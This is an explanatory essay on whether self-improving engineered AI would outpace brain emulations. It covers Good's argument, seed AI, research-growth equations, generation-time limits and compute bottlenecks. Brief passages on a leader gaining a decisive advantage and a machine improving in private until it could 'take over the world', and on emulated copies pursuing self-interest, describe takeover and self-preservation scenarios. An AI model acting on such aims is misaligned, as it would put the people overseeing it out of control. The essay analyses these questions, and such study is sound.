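# Would self-improving artificial minds outpace minds modelled on the human brain?

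## What is being compared, and how did the question arise?

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build the next. A strong enough loop could cause an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI progresses much faster than it could through human-led research. Researchers have argued about that prospect since the middle of the twentieth century. A narrower dispute is about which kind of mind would benefit most. Artificial minds might be copies or close relatives of human brains, or they might share nothing with a brain except what they had picked up from human writing. Some researchers expect the designs not based on the brain to outpace the brain-like ones. Others think that human-like designs could keep pace, or that runaway growth would stall before the difference mattered much.

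### Good's argument

The British statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of the idea. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, reasoned in three steps:

1. Suppose somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine, meaning one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So this machine could design better machines than people can.
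3. Those machines would be better designers again, and the process would repeat, leaving human intelligence further behind each time.

Good (1959) had already sketched the idea six years earlier in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM. He predicted an "explosion" once a machine was good enough to design its successor, and added that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race.

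The three steps do not specify what the machine is made of or where its design came from. Good's own candidate was at least partly brain-inspired, which is slightly awkward for people who cite the argument in support of AI that is not modelled on the brain. Good argued in the 1965 paper that whoever designs an ultraintelligent machine must first understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both, and then presented a theory of how groups of nerve cells store meaning and memories.

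In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) restated the argument with explicit premises and found that it depends mainly on the third step. If AI₁ is the first machine smarter than its makers, and δ is the margin, the chain continues only if each AIₙ can build an AIₙ₊₁ that is smarter than itself by at least δ. This requires a gain in intelligence to bring a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers called the proportionality thesis. The thesis might be false. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain in intelligence allows only a 5% gain in the next machine, then 2.5%, and so on. The improvements never stop, but together they raise intelligence by only about 21%, which is not an explosion. Smarter systems may also be not much better at designing systems. J. S. Hall pointed out a related gap. If humans can build an AI equal to a human, that AI can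 presumably build its equal too, but it does not follow that either will improve without limit.

Good expected the machine by 2000. Chalmers collected other similar forecasts, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 prediction of a "singularity" by 2021, which Yudkowsky later disowned. These failed forecasts are a reason to distrust the predicted dates, but they weaken the argument less because its three steps contain no dates.

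### The seed AI

Good's loop starts with a machine that is already smarter than any human. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, wanted it to start with a less capable one. In *Re: AI*, a message to a mailing list, Yudkowsky (1999) claimed to have coined the term "seed AI" and defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite both that code and its own architecture (the parts of its mind, how they connect and how they learn). The seed redesigns itself to be smarter, uses the new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it either exhausts the available hardware or becomes clever enough to build better hardware through nanotechnology. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later used the term in his book *Superintelligence*. According to the 2014 study notes *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, the term there refers to a modest AI that bootstraps itself into an impressive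 one.

Plenty of ordinary software changes itself, but Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, counted a program as recursively self-improving only if it gets better at improving itself. Some computer viruses rewrite their own code merely to hide, and other programs tune their own settings but soon run out of useful changes. Yampolskiy illustrated this with a program that speeds up other programs and is applied to itself. The first pass might make it 20% more efficient and the second 3%, and after a few more nothing is left to fix. In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that got better at improving itself.

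The term "recursive self-improvement" is now used more loosely than in the 1999 definition. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies it both to an AI that edits its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system. The broader sense fits how AI companies work, since existing models help write the code for their successors and run the experiments used to develop them. People can still be part of this process, whereas the loop Yudkowsky described in 1999 did not include them.

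### How today's AI learns

Almost every leading AI system is a neural network, a very large mathematical function built from simple units. Each unit adds up the numbers it receives, giving some more weight than others, and passes on a result. The design is loosely based on nerve cells. A new network has random weights and produces gibberish. It becomes useful through training, in which an algorithm repeatedly feeds it examples, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

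Developers first train large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous body of mostly human writing. They then usually add reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, and a person, another model or an automatic check (such as whether a program runs) scores the attempt. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. With an automatic check, the model can learn to do things that no human has demonstrated.

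All of this uses compute, the calculation available for training or running a system. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), estimates that compute for the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result by roughly a factor of three each year.

### The contestants

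An engineered mind is an AI designed without copying a brain, even if it learned from human text. A human-derived mind has a working design copied from, or closely modelled on, the human brain.

The purest human-derived mind is an emulation (also called an upload or "em"), a computer model of one particular brain, detailed enough to think and act as that brain would. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* lists three steps for making one: scanning a brain in great detail, translating the scans into a model, and running the model on sufficiently powerful hardware. In principle, the builders could succeed without understanding how the brain produces thought, much as a person can photocopy a page in a language they cannot read. A poor copy might still be humanlike without reproducing any particular person.

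Brain-inspired AI borrows the brain's learning methods or layout without copying any individual, and the category has no sharp boundaries. A system that reproduced most of the brain's organisation would belong with the human-derived minds, while one that used only a few key insights might, according to Bostrom, be very unlike a human. Artificial neural networks resemble real nerve tissue only in this distant way.

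Large language models are engineered minds. In *The space of minds*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described how they differ from brains: in physical material, learning algorithm, operation (a brain learns continuously, while a language model starts each session from fixed weights) and, above all, the pressures that shaped them. Natural selection shaped animals to survive, whereas language models are trained to imitate text, then to earn rewards on tasks, then to please users. Karpathy called them humanity's "first contact" with non-animal intelligence, but conceded that their training on human writing complicates the distinction. In an interview that Simon Willison excerpted on a weblog, Karpathy added that developers could and should make them somewhat more animal-like over time. Their classification could therefore change. For now, the text has given these models human knowledge and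 phrasing, and quite possibly some human habits of reasoning, but no copy of a brain's wiring.

### Four claims that tend to run together

"Engineered minds will outpace brain-like ones" can mean several things, and it is easy to slide from one to another without noticing.

"Outpace" can mean that engineered minds will arrive first. The evidence on this is mostly technical and concerns AI's progress across the full range of human work, compared with progress in brain scanning, translation and simulation. Expert opinion is a weaker guide. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Bostrom and Vincent Müller which asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, and let people pick more than one. Emulation got 0% among respondents from the 100 most-cited AI authors and 46% among participants at conferences on artificial general intelligence.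 A gap that wide probably reflects who was surveyed more than the prospects for emulation. The kind of mind that arrives first may also not stay ahead. Chalmers imagined emulations coming first and then, running on fast hardware or in large clusters, finding the way to a smarter kind of AI.

"Outpace" can also mean that engineered minds will improve faster once both kinds exist. That depends on generation time, which is how long one round of self-improvement takes, and on returns to research, which are how much further progress a given increase in research effort produces. Short rounds are not enough, since a mind that gains 1% a week falls behind one that gains 10% a month. Useful evidence would include how much of AI research AI can already do, how long experiments delay that research, and how much anyone could change in a brain emulation without breaking it. Much of the evidence people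 offer is beside the point because it compares software with living brains, rather than one kind of software with another. For example, Genewein and colleagues list the advantages of digital over biological intelligence, such as faster thinking, perfect copying and the ability to move to a better computer. An emulation would also be software, so it would have these three advantages too.

A third meaning is that engineered minds can reach a higher level, however long they take. Chalmers's case for this turns on what he called an extendible method, one that yields smarter systems when people improve it. Ordinary human reproduction makes human-level minds but is not obviously extendible, because getting better at it does not produce smarter children. Emulation has the same problem, since past a certain point a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent. Chalmers allowed that people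 might modify emulated brains to make them smarter, and the question is how far such changes could go. Evidence that the brain's design is close to the best possible would count against a large gap between engineered and brain-based minds. Evidence for a gap would be engineered systems that beat the best humans across many unrelated fields, especially if nothing brain-like could catch up. Physics and the inherent difficulty of certain computations would limit any mind.

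Some of these claims could be true while others are false. For example, engineered minds might arrive first and improve quickly, but then stop improving at a level of ability that emulations reach twenty years later.

The fourth and strongest claim is that the leader would gain a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals whether or not they agree. Even being much smarter would not automatically give the leader such an advantage. It would also have to improve faster than others could copy, buy or steal the improvements, and turn its intelligence into control of things like money, factories and weapons. To judge the claim, we would want to know how quickly advances leak from one developer to the next, how wide the gaps between developers get, and how often in history a small group with better tools has overrun everyone else.

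### Who holds what

Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once an ultraintelligent machine existed. Yudkowsky expects an AI that can rewrite itself to go far beyond the human level, perhaps very quickly. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky online in 2008, doubts that a small team or a single machine could improve itself in private until it could "take over the world". He has long argued that emulations may come first and transform the economy. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange and guest posts by Carl Shulman, who argued that emulations could also set off a sudden takeoff. Chalmers holds that superintelligence will probably follow human-level AI unless disaster, reluctance or deliberate prevention gets in the way, and he sees emulation as at most a stepping stone.

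Sceptics doubt runaway growth for different reasons. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) cites the record: no architecture had ever shown sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement, and human researchers had originated every major architectural breakthrough from 2023 to 2025. That was a fair point against claims that the explosion had already begun, but it is much weaker as a forecast, because Genewein and colleagues (2026) describe the automation of AI research by AI as having only just begun. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out another sceptical view, that research ideas eventually need testing in experiments that use a lot of compute, so a million extra AI researchers would mostly be queueing for the same machines. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers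 from AI companies and universities, who disagreed about the risks, the timing and whether an explosion is possible at all.

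## How could self-improvement run away, and what would stop it?

In Chalmers's example of shrinking gains, the self-improvement loop continues forever but never gets far. Whether a real loop would get further depends on how much extra research each improvement makes possible and how much harder it makes the next improvement to find. Economists and AI forecasters have put both effects into an equation simple enough to work through by hand.

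Let A stand for how good AI is. For now, treat it as efficiency, so that an AI with twice the A does the same work with half the compute. The simplest feedback loop makes the speed of improvement depend on the level of A itself:

growth in A per month = k × A^r

The constant k sets the overall pace and r sets the strength of the feedback. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord describes how A grows for different values of r. If r is 0, A rises by the same amount every month. If r is ½, A grows as the square of time, which is faster, though the percentage gain still falls from month to month. If r is 1, A grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the intervals shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time and A becomes infinite on a definite date. Mathematicians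 call this a singularity, and futurists took the term from them.

Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real AI to reach infinite capability. An equation with r above 1 might still describe AI progress for a while, just as an exponential equation describes the early growth of bacteria in a dish that soon fills up. It would probably stop being accurate sooner than an exponential would, but capability might have risen very far by then.

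### Putting AI into the research equation

The value of r need not be a guess. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones proposed an equation for how research produces better technology, and several recent models of self-improvement start from it:

growth in A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β)

L is the amount of research labour and δ (delta) is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for researchers repeating each other's work and getting in each other's way. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β (beta) allows for ideas getting harder to find. If β were zero, the same staff could improve A by the same percentage every year. If β is 1, that percentage halves each time A doubles.

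Percentage growth therefore declines if the research staff stays the same size. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have all needed substantially more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

AI could supply the extra labour. Suppose a company uses an amount of compute C to run AI researchers. The more efficient the software, the more researchers the same machines can run, so L = C × A. Put that into Jones's equation and it becomes:

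growth in A = δ × C^λ × A^(1 + λ − β)

If C stays fixed, this becomes the first equation with r = 1 + λ − β, so growth runs away whenever λ is greater than β. When A doubles, the AI workforce doubles, which speeds up research by a factor of 2^λ. But some of the easier ideas have already been found, which slows percentage growth by a factor of 2^β. If λ is greater than β, the speedup outweighs the slowdown and the next doubling comes sooner.

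The letter r has two meanings in the literature. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, whose 2025 paper on software-driven explosions shaped much of this debate, use it for the returns to research, λ/β, as do Chan and colleagues. When growth is steady, λ/β is roughly the number of times A doubles for each doubling of research effort. Both versions of r have their threshold at 1, because each passes 1 when λ passes β, but their values differ away from that threshold. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.3, Ord's r is 1.3 and the other r is 2.

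The derivation assumes that AI does all of the research. It also leaves out AI getting smarter, because A here is only efficiency. Marcus Hutter (2012) made a similar distinction between speed and intelligence in *Can intelligence explode?*, when he asked what it could even mean for intelligence to explode. Ord calls the runaway case a "labour explosion" and treats it as something like a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent and would presumably work on both efficiency and intelligence.

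The algebra is the same whatever the researchers run on. A large population of emulated scientists could also supply L, and better emulation software would let the same computers run more of them. Any difference between engineered and human-derived minds must come from β, which reflects how soon the useful changes run out, or from the time each round of improvement takes.

### A worked example

If λ − β = 0.5, each doubling of A raises the percentage growth rate by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, so each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes four months, the next ones take about 2.8, 2, 1.4, 1 and 0.7 months, and so on. The infinite series adds up to about 13.7 months, which is when the singularity occurs.

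Suppose, more realistically, that each trip round the loop gives one doubling and takes at least a month. The first five doublings are unaffected and bring A to 32 times its starting level after about 11.2 months. From then on, A doubles once a month. At 13.7 months, when A would have reached infinity without the one-month minimum, it has reached 128 times its starting level.

If λ − β is −0.5 instead, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the one before. Progress never stops, but the tenth doubling alone takes seven and a half years.

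| Level of A, relative to the start | Months if λ − β = 0.5 | Same, but no loop under one month | Months if λ − β = 0 | Months if λ − β = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4 | 4 |
| 8 times | 8.8 | 8.8 | 12 | 18 |
| 32 times | 11.2 | 11.2 | 20 | 45 |
| 128 times | 12.4 | 13.2 | 28 | 100 |
| 1,024 times | 13.2 | 16.2 | 40 | 299 |

The first doubling is the same in all four columns, so an observer who saw only that doubling could not tell them apart. The restricted and unrestricted versions of the fast case match exactly through the first three doublings.

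### Is λ really larger than β?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the returns to research, λ/β, for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Their central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, all above the threshold of 1 for explosive progress. But the estimates are very uncertain. The 90% intervals are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

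Chan and colleagues, who include the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, worked out what the central estimates would imply. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39 and each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. They started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how fast better software is reducing the compute needed for training. With AI doing all the research and nothing else slowing progress, AI would be advancing ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. Less than two months later, the same equation gives infinitely fast progress, so it must stop holding by about then, if not sooner.

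The λ of 1.40 looks odd, because in Jones's model λ is at most 1, since extra researchers duplicate each other's work. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of discovery. The figure more likely reflects some other effect, though AI researchers may help each other that much.

 

The AI workforce and the supply of compute grew together over the period the data cover, so some of the gains that the estimates credit to researchers may have come from added compute. Chan and colleagues accept that this would bias the returns upward. With λ at Jones's maximum of 1 and β still at 1.01, the loop would fall just short of running away. This check is rough, because both exponents come from the same data and changing one would change the other, but it shows that a small change in the estimates can determine whether the loop runs away. The measure of labour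 is also crude, because Ho and Whitfill counted the people who had published papers in each field. Other errors could bias the returns downward. For instance, most estimates ignore improvements made after a model's initial training, and a count of researchers misses the value of a few brilliant ones.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, used a similar model to guess at the size of the effect. They judged that such an explosion would have about a 60% chance of squeezing more than three years of AI progress into under a year, and about a 20% chance of squeezing in more than ten years. Both estimates depend on the same disputed returns.

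Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use a different calculation in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to estimate whether the loop has already crossed the threshold. They multiply three quantities: the returns to research, the amount by which a more capable AI increases research effort, and the amount by which better algorithms raise capability. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without outside help. They take the returns to research to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. On their figures, the loop would sustain itself only if each extra point on the index increased research effort by at least 15%. Even the fourfold speed-up reported by Anthropic's staff, which they think is an overestimate,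 amounts to only about 9% a point. They conclude that the loop is not yet self-sustaining but is probably getting stronger.

### Each loop takes time

The equations above treat improvement as continuous, as if A rose a little every instant and each gain immediately fed back into research. Actual AI development goes in steps. A person or an AI designs a change, trains or modifies a model, and then puts the new model to work. Ord compares this with feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. The sound has to travel back to the microphone before it can be amplified again, so the volume also rises in steps. At a distance of 30 metres, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, which is short enough to treat as continuous, but a step in AI development can take months.

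Steps make a singularity much harder to reach. If every loop takes a month, there are twelve loops in a year. Each adds a finite amount to A, so A is still finite at the end of the year, however enormous the gains. The only way to reach infinity by a given date is to complete infinitely many loops before it, and Ord proves that this takes two things:

- **The Zeno condition.** Generation times must shrink so fast that their sum is finite. Loops of ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a month, and so on, add up to one month. Loops of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a month also get shorter for ever, but their sum has no limit, so they do not qualify.
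- **The boundlessness condition.** The gains must add up to more than any finite level. They can be small, and can even shrink from loop to loop, as long as their total has no ceiling.

Exceeding one condition by a wide margin does not make up for failing the other. Ord gives the example of a loop that multiplies A by 2^A in each generation, which soon produces numbers too large to write down. This loop still has no singularity if its generation times shrink only as 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. A loop with tiny, diminishing gains does have one if its generation times shrink slightly faster than that.

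Chalmers's proportionality thesis satisfies the boundlessness condition, because if each AI improves on its predecessor by the same percentage, A has no ceiling. But the thesis doesn't specify how long each generation takes to build. If each takes two years, a steady 10% gain per generation is rather slow exponential growth. In Chalmers's counterexample, where the gains shrink, faster loops would only make A reach its ceiling sooner.

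In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff described a loop that passes both tests. Suppose computer speeds double every two years and AI takes over the work of designing the chips. After the first doubling, the AI designers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and the whole infinite series takes four years. In practice, factories cannot keep installing new machinery faster just because the chip designers think faster.

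Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring the generation time, meaning the time each round of improvement takes, arbitrarily close to zero. Replacing the most advanced chipmaking technology takes decades, improving a model's initial training takes months, and changing the software around a finished model can take seconds. But these software changes affect only a small part of what makes an AI good, and would soon stop yielding improvements if the model itself stayed the same. A true singularity is impossible as long as there is some minimum generation time.

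Growth could still be fast with a floor on the time each loop takes. Chan and colleagues report that leading training runs can take three months or more. If three months were the floor in the worked example, the acceleration would end after the first loop, but A would then double every three months, a 16-fold gain each year. In the example, each loop also gives exactly one doubling. If later loops gave larger gains, growth would keep accelerating despite the floor, though it would never reach a singularity. Ord calls this the default whenever the gain per loop rises more than in proportion to A.

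If each loop multiplies A by a roughly constant factor, which Ord finds quite plausible, an explosion would go through four phases:

1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at the familiar rate.
2. AI takes over more of the research and generation times fall towards machine speed, so growth is faster than exponential.
3. Generation times reach their floor. Growth is exponential again, at a much higher rate.
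4. A approaches some upper limit and levels off.

That upper limit may be far below the greatest intelligence that physics allows. A self-improvement loop could reach the limits of silicon chips, neural networks or the available data. It could also stall early because of some weakness in the AI that started it. Two intelligence explosions that began with different designs could therefore stop at different levels of intelligence, which matters for whether engineered minds would outpace minds confined to the brain's design.

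AI could be dangerous even if self-improvement didn't run away. If AI made research ten times as fast and never accelerated it further, society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year.

### Can more researchers make up for a lack of compute?

In the equation L = C × A, compute is used only to run researchers, but those researchers also need compute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90% of its research compute in 2024 on experiments and about 10% on the final training of its models. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI could match top human researchers at today's running costs, OpenAI's machines could support the equivalent of 2 million to 200 million of them. But those AI researchers would not have a thousand times as many computers to test their ideas on.

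What happens next depends on how well thought can replace experiment. At one extreme, a larger workforce plans better and learns as much from a few small tests as people now learn from many large ones. At the other, every idea needs a test of a fixed size, and extra researchers only add to the ideas waiting to be tested. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, uses data on how companies' use of staff and compute changed with the relative prices of the two to estimate where AI research lies between these extremes. The result depends on whether useful experiments have to grow in step with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not produce an explosion. Nobody has established whether they do, and Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive.

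More efficient algorithms would not by themselves let a company run more full-scale tests. Suppose it has enough compute for 100 such tests a year. An algorithm that gets twice as much out of each run would improve both the tests and the final model, but the company could still run only 100 tests. To get around this limit, researchers would need to learn about large models from small ones. They can already do this to some extent, because performance often improves predictably with scale, and a huge AI workforce might work on better ways to extrapolate.

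Small tests may not be a reliable guide to how well an algorithm works at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that many algorithmic improvements help mainly at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite their estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for initial training by a factor of about 2.5 a year at the largest scale, compared with 1.5 at small scale. If this pattern is inherent to AI, a new algorithm might bring little benefit until large enough computers are available. Cunningham and colleagues also give a more hopeful explanation, which is that researchers may have found algorithms that suit large computers because they expected to have them. With a fixed supply of machines, they would look for other kinds of algorithms.

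A single part of the work that is hard to improve can also be a bottleneck. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute a thousandfold reduces the total by almost half, and cutting it a millionfold saves hardly any more. Cunningham and colleagues expect such "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the unimproved part limits it. The start of a spurt would be easy to mistake for the start of an explosion.

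Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain even the current rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, reinforcement learning with automatic checks can help make up for the shortage. AI research is fairly well suited to this method because an AI can make a change and measure the result, whereas biology depends on slower and more expensive feedback from the physical world. Self-improvement might therefore continue in the subjects it depends on while progress elsewhere lags.

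### Do smarter designers keep making proportionately smarter machines?

Chalmers defended the proportionality thesis briefly, arguing that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person may be fairly small, but it led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. This is thin support because it is one comparison at one level of ability, from a time when computing was new and its easiest discoveries had not yet been made. For the thesis to be true, something similar must hold at every later level.

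The philosopher David Thorstad makes this kind of objection in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). The hypothesis is that self-improving AI would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human, and Thorstad argues that its defenders have not adequately supported the growth assumptions behind it. Harris's *Summary* of the paper gives transistor counts as an example. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. They plainly did not, so each gain in intelligence seems to need a much larger gain in hardware.

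Genewein and colleagues allow for the same possibility. If each equal step in ability takes ten times the effective compute, even exponential growth in effective compute yields only steady progress. They also regard sustained singular growth as a strong assumption, because friction normally bends such curves into an S-shape well before they turn vertical. But they say nobody knows when friction would set in for AI research.

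Thorstad's evidence is stronger support for a limit on how intelligent the machines would become than for the claim that the loop would die out. The runaway in Jones's equation comes from having more researchers, and the number of researchers can double without any of them getting smarter. To rule it out, one has to show that β is larger than λ, or that a limit on something like compute would prevent it. But Thorstad's evidence does weaken any easy inference from "AI research accelerates" to "AI becomes vastly more intelligent than people", because a very large number of mediocre researchers may never do the work of one great one.

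In a 2017 essay arguing against runaway self-improvement, the AI researcher François Chollet pointed out that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools for making discoveries. Yet scientific progress has been roughly steady while the effort devoted to it has grown exponentially. In Jones's terms, this is evidence that β is well above zero, and it agrees with the history of chips, farming and drugs. The comparison is weaker for the other half of the loop, because an improvement in AI software immediately allows the same computers to run more AI researchers, while a discovery in physics does not create more physicists.

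Ord notes that Chollet later, in 2019, defined intelligence as how efficiently a system learns a wide variety of skills, given its experience, built-in knowledge and compute. By this definition, an AI that does better on tests only because it has had more training has not become more intelligent. A self-improvement loop could therefore produce excellent AI engineers that still learn slowly in unfamiliar settings. Cunningham and colleagues think that, in the near term, progress is more likely to accelerate only in easily checked work than across the board. They add that narrow systems used to improve test scores might happen to find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which could quickly broaden the progress.

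### How would anyone recognise an explosion?

Even people who agree on what intelligence is have no agreed way to measure it. For example, computer chess has improved at a roughly steady rate on the usual Elo rating scale. But Elo is a logarithm of the odds of winning, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds themselves. Ord points out that neither measure is obviously the right one. This is a problem for Thorstad's argument as well as the arguments for an explosion, because whether intelligence grows more slowly than hardware depends on the units used to measure intelligence.

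A singularity is less sensitive to the choice of scale, because if a quantity grows without limit, so does its logarithm. But some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. For example, if an AI becomes perfectly reliable at a certain kind of task, the average time it works before making a mistake becomes infinite, even though its success rate has only risen from 99.9% to 100%. Ord gives the same warning about the popular "time horizon" measure from METR, an AI evaluation group, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. An AI with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it might still lack creativity or learn less efficiently than a person.

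Rising growth rates are not conclusive either. If some measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued indefinitely, growth would be faster than exponential but the measure would never become infinite. Many people would still take those first months for the approach of a singularity. No finite amount of data can show which kind of curve growth is following, because a self-improvement loop can speed up or slow down later. Ord suggests that governments might require the leading companies to report their generation times, particularly for initial training and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

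## What could an engineered mind change about itself that a copied brain could not?

In the research equation, an engineered mind can pull ahead of an emulation only if it has more useful changes to make or can make them faster. Yudkowsky listed the advantages that artificial minds might have over humans. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) surveys the same topic and often considers emulations separately. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces a list of ten advantages from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014).

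Most of these comparisons are between software and living people, so each advantage needs checking again with an emulation in the human's place.

### Speed

By Bostrom's figures, neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a computer processor runs through about 2 billion cycles a second, 10 million times as many. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to 120 metres a second, and optical links between processors carry them at up to 300 million metres a second. Slow signals also limit a brain's size. If any two parts of a brain must exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds, the brain can be at most about 60 centimetres across. An electronic mind with the same time limit could be the size of a dwarf planet.

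An emulation would run on the same chips as an engineered mind, so it would get the same benefit from their speed. Neither would think 10 million times faster than a person, because a chip does only a small step of arithmetic per cycle, and updating one simulated neuron takes many steps. But an engineered mind might run faster than an emulation on the same computer. Sotala points out that its designers can use any method that works, whereas an emulation has to reproduce the brain's method, which evolved to suit living tissue. Sotala adds that even a 10% lead in speed would give a mind about five extra weeks of thinking time a year.

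Speed also affects which methods a mind can use. Neurons are slow, so anything a brain does in under a second can involve at most about a hundred sequential steps, and the brain compensates by doing an enormous number of things at once. A faithful emulation would do the same hundred steps sooner, while an engineered mind could have billion-step procedures built into its ordinary thinking. The emulation could run such a procedure as a separate program, as a person uses a calculator, but Yudkowsky imagined closer integration, in which a chess champion could write search programs that fed directly into his intuitive sense of the board.

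Current language models do not have this advantage either. They produce each fragment of text by passing numbers through a fixed stack of layers, usually between a few dozen and a little over a hundred. For longer calculations they write out intermediate steps or run a separate program, much as people do.

### Copies, backups and pauses

Raising a child in the United States costs between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years, according to a 2010 estimate that Sotala cites, and the child may need further training before doing productive work. Copying a digital mind, whether emulated or engineered, costs only as much as the hardware to run the copy. Operators could also back up or pause either kind of mind, or test a change on thousands of copies and keep the best.

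Sotala describes Carl Shulman's suggestion for how emulations could avoid fatigue. The operator saves the emulation when it is rested and motivated, deletes it when it tires, and starts again from the saved version. But the fresh copy knows nothing the tired one learned that day.

Bostrom expected a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs with a common goal, to avoid the conflicts of interest that hamper large human organisations. But if the original's goal was to look after itself, the copies would not share a goal, because each would look after itself. Sotala thought brain emulations might cooperate no better than people do now, unless the original was someone who would accept deletion as long as other copies survived. Engineers designing an artificial mind could try to build it without self-interest.

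### Memory and new senses

Human working memory holds only about four or five items at once, and an emulation would inherit that limit. Language models can already draw on hundreds of pages of text at once, though not always reliably. Sotala suggested that extra processors might give a mind something like a larger working memory, with more trains of thought running in parallel. Developers of an engineered mind can use extra processors to train a bigger network. Operators of an emulation could easily use them to run more copies, but to enlarge one mind they would have to connect new neurons to a brain that already works.

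More processors would not necessarily make either kind faster. If a fraction f of the work can run in parallel, then n processors speed up the whole by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Under Amdahl's law, if 95% of a task can run in parallel, adding processors can make the whole task at most 20 times as fast, because the remaining 5% still takes as long as before.

Digital minds might also share memories directly. Bostrom imagined a billion copies of an AI synchronising their databases every hour, so that each knew what all the others had learned. Sharing memories this way requires a standard format, which he thought first-generation emulations would not have. A person's memory of Paris, for example, is stored in connections that have no exact counterpart in anyone else's brain.

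Neural networks have only a partial advantage in sharing what they learn. During training, many copies of a network process different examples, and software combines their adjustments into one new set of weights. This works because the copies start with the same weights. If two networks learned separately, their weights do not correspond, so nobody can simply move a skill from one to the other. Copies of a single emulation would also start with identical connections, so their recent memories might be easier to merge than those of two different people, though nobody knows whether either copy's memories would survive.

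More speculatively, an engineered mind might give itself new senses. Bostrom noted that seeing feels effortless only because people have brain machinery dedicated to it. A mind with similar machinery for engineering or business strategy might find those effortless too. Yudkowsky proposed a "codic cortex" for computer code. It would let a mind see that two differently written programs do the same thing, much as the visual cortex lets people see a blue object as blue in both white and yellow light.

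An emulation's engineers would have to build any new part and then connect it to a brain that had evolved without it. The makers of language models instead trained a general-purpose network on large amounts of code, and any specialised machinery it has for programming developed during training. New abilities of this kind may therefore depend less on how well a mind can design its own parts than on whether anyone can train it again.

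### Goals and biases

Sotala suggested that an emulation might edit out boredom, while an engineered mind might never have it. The same could be true of biases. People asked how much a company will grow over the next five years tend to answer the easier question of how fast it has been growing so far. An emulation would start with this habit and might try to remove it, whereas a mind designed from scratch need not have it. Today's language models, however, may well have picked it up from the human writing they learned from.

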